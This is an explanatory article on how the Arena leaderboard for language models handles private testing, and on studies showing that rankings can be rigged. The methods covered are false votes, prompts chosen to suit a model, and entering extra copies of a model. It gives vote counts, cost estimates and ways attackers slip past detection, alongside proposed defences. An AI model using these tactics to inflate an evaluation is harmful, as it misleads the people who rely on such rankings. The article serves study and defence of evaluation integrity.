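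The rules are looser for unreleased models. Arena tests each one under its own codename until it has enough votes or the developer withdraws it, then gives the developer the results privately. The policy now openly allows developers to test multiple versions, "subject to our system's constraints". Arena also shares conversations from these tests with the developers, so a developer that tests more versions still gets more data.

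If a model with votes from private testing is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary. Arena introduced this label in September 2025. The rule is broader than the one Arena had promised, because it applies even if the developer tested only one version. But it is vaguer about when the label is removed, requiring "enough" new votes instead of the promised 2,000.

These rules adopt only part of what the critics recommended:

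| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested versions | Only the developer sees the scores of versions it does not release |
| Set a public limit on private versions per developer | No fixed limit |
| Set clear criteria for retiring models | Examples of reasons, but Arena reserves the right to decide |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
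| Publish all tested models, retirements and sampling rates | A public list of retired models |

The retirement list is a clear improvement because readers no longer have to infer from vote counts which models were retired. However, the retirement criteria have become looser. Arena may retire a model because a newer one exists in the same series or because several companies offer better and cheaper ones, but the policy no longer mentions a minimum of 3,000 votes.

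Arena could remove the lucky excess entirely by scoring released models only on votes cast after their release. The intervals would be wider at first, but a model that visitors are keen to try should collect 1,000 new votes quickly. Arena has already restricted scores to recent votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason. In May 2026, two weeks after listing OpenAI's image model gpt-image-2, it updated the model's score to reflect Arena's "full user base", so the first score had presumably come from only some of Arena's users.

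A fixed limit on private versions would be harder for Arena to adopt, because the companies whose models it ranks are also paying customers of its evaluation service. When Arena changed two of its scores for agents in autumn 2026, it wrote that it wanted "the community and our customers" to understand why. Arena's policy does not link a model's score to payment, and Arena allowed private testing long before it had a product to sell. But the policy does not require Arena to publish how many versions each company has tested, so readers can't check whether paying customers get to test more versions than other companies.

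## Can a ranking be manipulated, and what protects it?

In tests on old votes, researchers moved many models up by ten places or more. They exploited three weak points: visitors can vote dishonestly, visitors can choose prompts that suit one model and then vote honestly, and developers can enter extra models that change the order of the others.

All three work partly because a Bradley-Terry fit behaves much like a Borda count, so a model's place depends on how its rivals do against other models. A false vote can therefore help a model that isn't in the battle. If B is just ahead of A, a vote for C over B lowers B's score and narrows its lead over A.

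Extra entries can change the order without a single false vote. Suppose a site has four models and 100 battles on each pair:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45 | 80 | 60 | 185 |
| B | 55 | – | 60 | 90 | 205 |

B leads A by 205 wins to 185. If someone enters two copies of C, A wins another 160 battles and B only another 120, so A then leads by 345 wins to 325.

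### Gains of up to 45 places

Fleisig and colleagues tried all three methods on more than 100,000 public votes on 55 models. They could add up to 10,000 votes or prompts, about a tenth of the data, and up to ten copies of a model.

| Method | Largest gain | Models that gained more than ten places |
|---|---|---|
| False votes, each chosen by recalculating the scores | 20 places | 23 |
| False votes, chosen by a simple rule | 15 places | 21 |
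| Prompts in a language that suits the model | 15 places | not reported |
| Extra entries | 15 places | not reported |
| Extra entries, then chosen prompts | 45 places | 9 |

The 45-place gain is an extreme case, and extra entries alone raised models by an average of only 2.74 places. Models gained the most places from false votes and extra entries when many rivals had slightly higher scores, because a small increase then moved them past the whole group.

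The reported gains from choosing prompts that favor a model may be too high. Prompts in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and prompts in Croatian raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. But the researchers produced these gains by copying existing battles in each model's best language, not by collecting new votes, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. If a model did well in those 20 by luck, copying them hundreds of times would make it look stronger than it is. The researchers' regression supports this suspicion, because models gained more when their best language had fewer battles. Luck may not explain all of the gains, though, since grouping prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of language still produced gains of up to 14 places.

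Large rankings are harder to move because the number of changes needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Arena's text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so a tenth of that would be over 500,000 changes. Gains of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes, but that could still mean up to 100,000. Arena's rankings for code and search are closer in size to the test data. The researchers did not try this on a live site, and their main results for false votes assume that the attacker knows which models wrote the answers.

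### How many false votes it takes

Arena's team helped with an earlier study, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025). It used about 1.7 million past votes and a simulated attacker who recognised one target model with 95% accuracy and voted only when that model seemed to be in the battle. Every prompt the attacker sends counts as an interaction, whether or not the attacker then votes.

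| Move | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many interactions because, if all 129 models are shown equally often, the target appears in only about one battle in 65. A newly released model is easier to manipulate, since the site may show it more often. If the target appeared in a fifth of all battles, 696 votes would take about 3,500 interactions instead of 45,000. New models also have fewer votes, so each false vote changes their scores more.

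*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who tries to promote a target model by voting in every battle, including those without the target. With 20,000 votes, a little over 1% of the total, the attacker raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who concentrated on the target's own battles. The target rose five or six places even when it never appeared in a battle. Adding 100,000 honest votes barely reduced the gain.

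Min and colleagues write that hundreds of false votes are enough to improve a model's rank, but their ten-place gains took 20,000 votes. The models they targeted started around 92nd place on average, so these gains don't show how far the same votes would move a leading model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed fewer changes to move a chosen model, but their method selects the most useful battles to change. A visitor to Arena can't do this, because they can't choose the models in a blind battle.

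### Whether anyone has done it

None of these studies documents vote rigging on a live leaderboard. In a note in the January 2025 study, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempts. That is limited reassurance, because the statement is almost two years old and a careful attacker's votes can look much like anyone else's. A high rank has probably also become more valuable to developers since then.

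There is better evidence that the site was open to such attempts. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues ran a program on the site that its bot checks evidently did not stop. They also submitted two identical models, and the site scored both. But they weren't trying to rig the ranking, and the site discards the kind of votes their program cast, so neither test shows that false votes would have counted.

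### Making false votes expensive

Huang and colleagues estimated what an attack would cost with this formula:

cost = (number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of actions × price of an action) + cost of learning to recognise the model

Without any defences, an attacker needs only one account and actions are almost free, so the attack costs about $440, the cost of learning to recognise the model. Chatbot Arena was never that exposed. When the study came out, the site already had Cloudflare bot protection, usage limits and a test for malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs.

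Logins and usage limits work best together. If each account allowed only 100 interactions, an attacker would need 450 accounts, each with its own email address or phone number, to make the 45,000 interactions that move a model from second to first. Most honest visitors already have an email address or phone number, so a login costs them little money, but some may leave or ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. Usage limits can affect honest visitors more directly. The researchers suggest the median visitor's usage as one possible limit, which would restrict almost half of honest visitors, especially the most active ones, who supply a large share of the votes.

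Requiring a CAPTCHA for every vote would make each fake vote more expensive, because services that solve these puzzles charge for each one. It would also interrupt every honest voter.

The site could instead reject or reduce the weight of prompts that someone has used before. An attacker would then have to learn to recognise the target's answers to each new prompt, at about $2.20 per prompt. If every interaction needed a new prompt, moving from second to first would cost about $99,000. If the rule counted only prompts from battles that received a vote, the attacker would need new prompts only for the 696 votes, which would cost about $1,500. Arena's current deduplication is much weaker than either version because it limits only the most frequent prompts. A stricter rule would discard more honest votes, because honest visitors repeat prompts too.

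Even $99,000 might not deter a large AI company that expected a high rank to bring in customers. A developer might also avoid most of that cost, because it can recognise its own model more easily than an outsider. The researchers accept that no defence would stop a rich attacker who hired enough real people to vote. These measures therefore protect the ranking mainly against individuals and small groups.

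### Finding false votes

A site can also look for visitors whose votes are unusual. Huang and colleagues calculated how likely a visitor's votes would be if the visitor had ordinary preferences, then compared that likelihood with the likelihoods for simulated honest visitors. The test flags a visitor whose votes are less likely than those of 99% of the simulated visitors, so it should wrongly flag about 1% of honest visitors.

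One detection method caught attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't include the model they were targeting, but not those who followed the published ranking in these battles. A proposed fix is to add small random errors to the published scores, so that the votes of anyone who copied the altered ranking would differ from those of real voters. Larger errors make attackers easier to catch but also put more models in the wrong order, which is a serious drawback for a site whose main purpose is to publish an accurate ranking.

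Min and colleagues tested a simpler rule that suspends anyone who gives the same response in 100 battles in a row. The rule removed about 80% of the gain for an attacker who skipped every battle without the target model, but it does little against someone who varies their responses. The researchers also tried the test for unusual voting on the attacker who votes in every battle. At first it worked well, but when about 20% of the attacker's votes were ordinary, it caught only 20% of cases and the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain.

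Another defence discards individual votes that contradict the expected result, without trying to identify the voter. With a threshold of 70%, it ignores any vote against a model that is expected to beat its opponent more than 70% of the time. In the simulation, this cut the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. Applying the filter to every vote would badly distort the ranking. A model with a true win rate of 71% against an opponent should lose 29 of every 100 battles, but the filter would delete all 29 losses, and the model would appear to win every time.

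Fleisig and colleagues recommend that sites stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting. This would hinder an attacker who waits for one model to appear, but not one who votes in every battle. It would also affect many honest visitors, because most conversations on Arena end without a vote. If the site made people vote before they could continue, many would probably click at random.

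### Limiting the effect of chosen prompts

Tests for unusual voters are a poor defence against people who choose prompts to favour one model, because their votes can be honest. Someone who thinks a model is good at Hungarian can submit Hungarian questions all day and vote for whichever answer is better. A site can't easily distinguish this from a rise in Hungarian visitors.

One remedy is to sort prompts into groups and give each group equal weight, so that adding prompts to one group does not increase its share of the score. The drawback is that it takes few votes to influence a small group. Suppose a site gives 40 languages equal weight and Croatian has only 200 votes. Another 200 votes would make up half of the Croatian result, or 1.25% of the overall score. In an unweighted ranking with 5 million votes, an attacker would need about 63,000 votes for the same share. Equal weighting still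 limits the damage, because Croatian votes can never determine more than 2.5% of the score.

A site also has to choose the groups in advance, and groups based on language don't stop someone from favouring a topic. Fleisig and colleagues sketch a version of Bradley-Terry without fixed groups. It measures how similar prompts and answers are, and gives a new battle less influence if it resembles earlier ones. They haven't tested it, and measuring the similarity of so many battles could take a lot of computation.

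### Why copies of a model help

A company can improve its chance of ranking first by entering copies of its own model, even if everyone votes honestly and Bradley-Terry describes their preferences perfectly. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, attribute this to a "lottery ticket" effect, because each copy gets its own votes and so another chance of a lucky score. If 20 companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 5% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 24 models, and its chance rises to about 21%.

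Private testing can produce a similar gain, but here all the copies are public, and the company benefits because people notice its highest-ranked model. Each copy also adds a competitor, which can raise or lower the other models' scores. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes on each pair. With enough of both, a company benefits from copying any model that has a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking the company cares about.

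A simulation of this effect used Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. In the rankings for expert prompts, coding and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single copy raised some models by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller in the text ranking, which had more votes, and close to zero for the very best models. The simulation ranked models by score alone, so many of these gains could disappear if readers treated overlapping intervals as ties.

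More votes reduce the lottery-ticket effect, but they would not prevent the change of leader in the four-model example, because A really does beat C more often than B does. A site therefore needs a different defence against each problem.

### Asking companies to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a method, You-Rank-We-Rank, to remove the benefit of copies. Each company ranks its own models, and no model can score higher than one its company ranked above it.

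Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model, and they score 1510 and 1520 by chance. The method lowers the second score to 1510 if the company ranked the first copy higher, and leaves both scores unchanged if it ranked the second higher. The company's best score is always that of the copy it named as best, so a second copy gives it no extra chance of a lucky result. This works even if the site doesn't know that the models are identical.

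In the simulations, copies gained almost nothing under this method, though a few models still rose by up to about two places. The overall ranking also became more accurate when companies ranked their models correctly, and usually even when they made some mistakes.

Companies won't always want to rank their own models honestly. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open one, but only the open one could top any leaderboard, and only the one for open models. If the company honestly ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky score for that model also lowers the open one's score. The researchers' solution is to apply the correction separately within each leaderboard, but the same two models could then appear in a different order on different leaderboards.

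A more serious problem is that models arrive on a real site one at a time. A company could enter a copy, see its score, then enter another copy and rank it above the first, repeating this until one got a lucky score. A site would have to restrict such changes, although companies have good reasons to rank a new model above their old ones. The researchers also assumed that every pair received the same number of votes, and they did not include style control.

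### Limiting entries and changing the formula

A simpler defence is to limit how many similar models a company can enter. Arena removes some near-copies over time by retiring older models in a series, but its policy sets no fixed limit on how many can be on the site at once. A strict limit would be hard to enforce because the site may not have access to a model's weights, and a developer could disguise a copy with small changes. It could also exclude useful entries, since Arena lists some models several times under different reasoning settings. Adding many copies is already slow because Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model.

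Fleisig and colleagues instead propose changing the ranking formula. They draw on a variant of the Borda count that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The Pacific island country of Nauru uses this harmonic version in its elections, while Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some of its elections. Political scientists have found strategic voting and extra candidates in both countries, but these tactics seem much less effective in Nauru.

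For language models, the method first ranks each model by how many others it beats head to head. It then gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models:

weight of a win = (1 − β) + β / the winner's rank

When β is 0, this is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The table shows how much extra entries could help a model at each setting. The last column gives the number of pairs, out of 1,485, that changed order before anyone added an entry, calculated from the researchers' rank correlations.

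| β | Average gain in places | Largest gain in places | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 2.63 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 40 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 110 |

The researchers prefer a β of 0.75, which reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain. A β of 0.5 looks like a better compromise because it lowered both and changed the original order less.

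Either setting also favours models that already rank highly. Suppose the top two models face each other in 100 battles and win 50 each. With β at 0.75, each win counts as 1 for the top-ranked model but 0.625 for the other. Based on those battles alone, the top-ranked model would lead by about 82 points, although voters chose each equally often.
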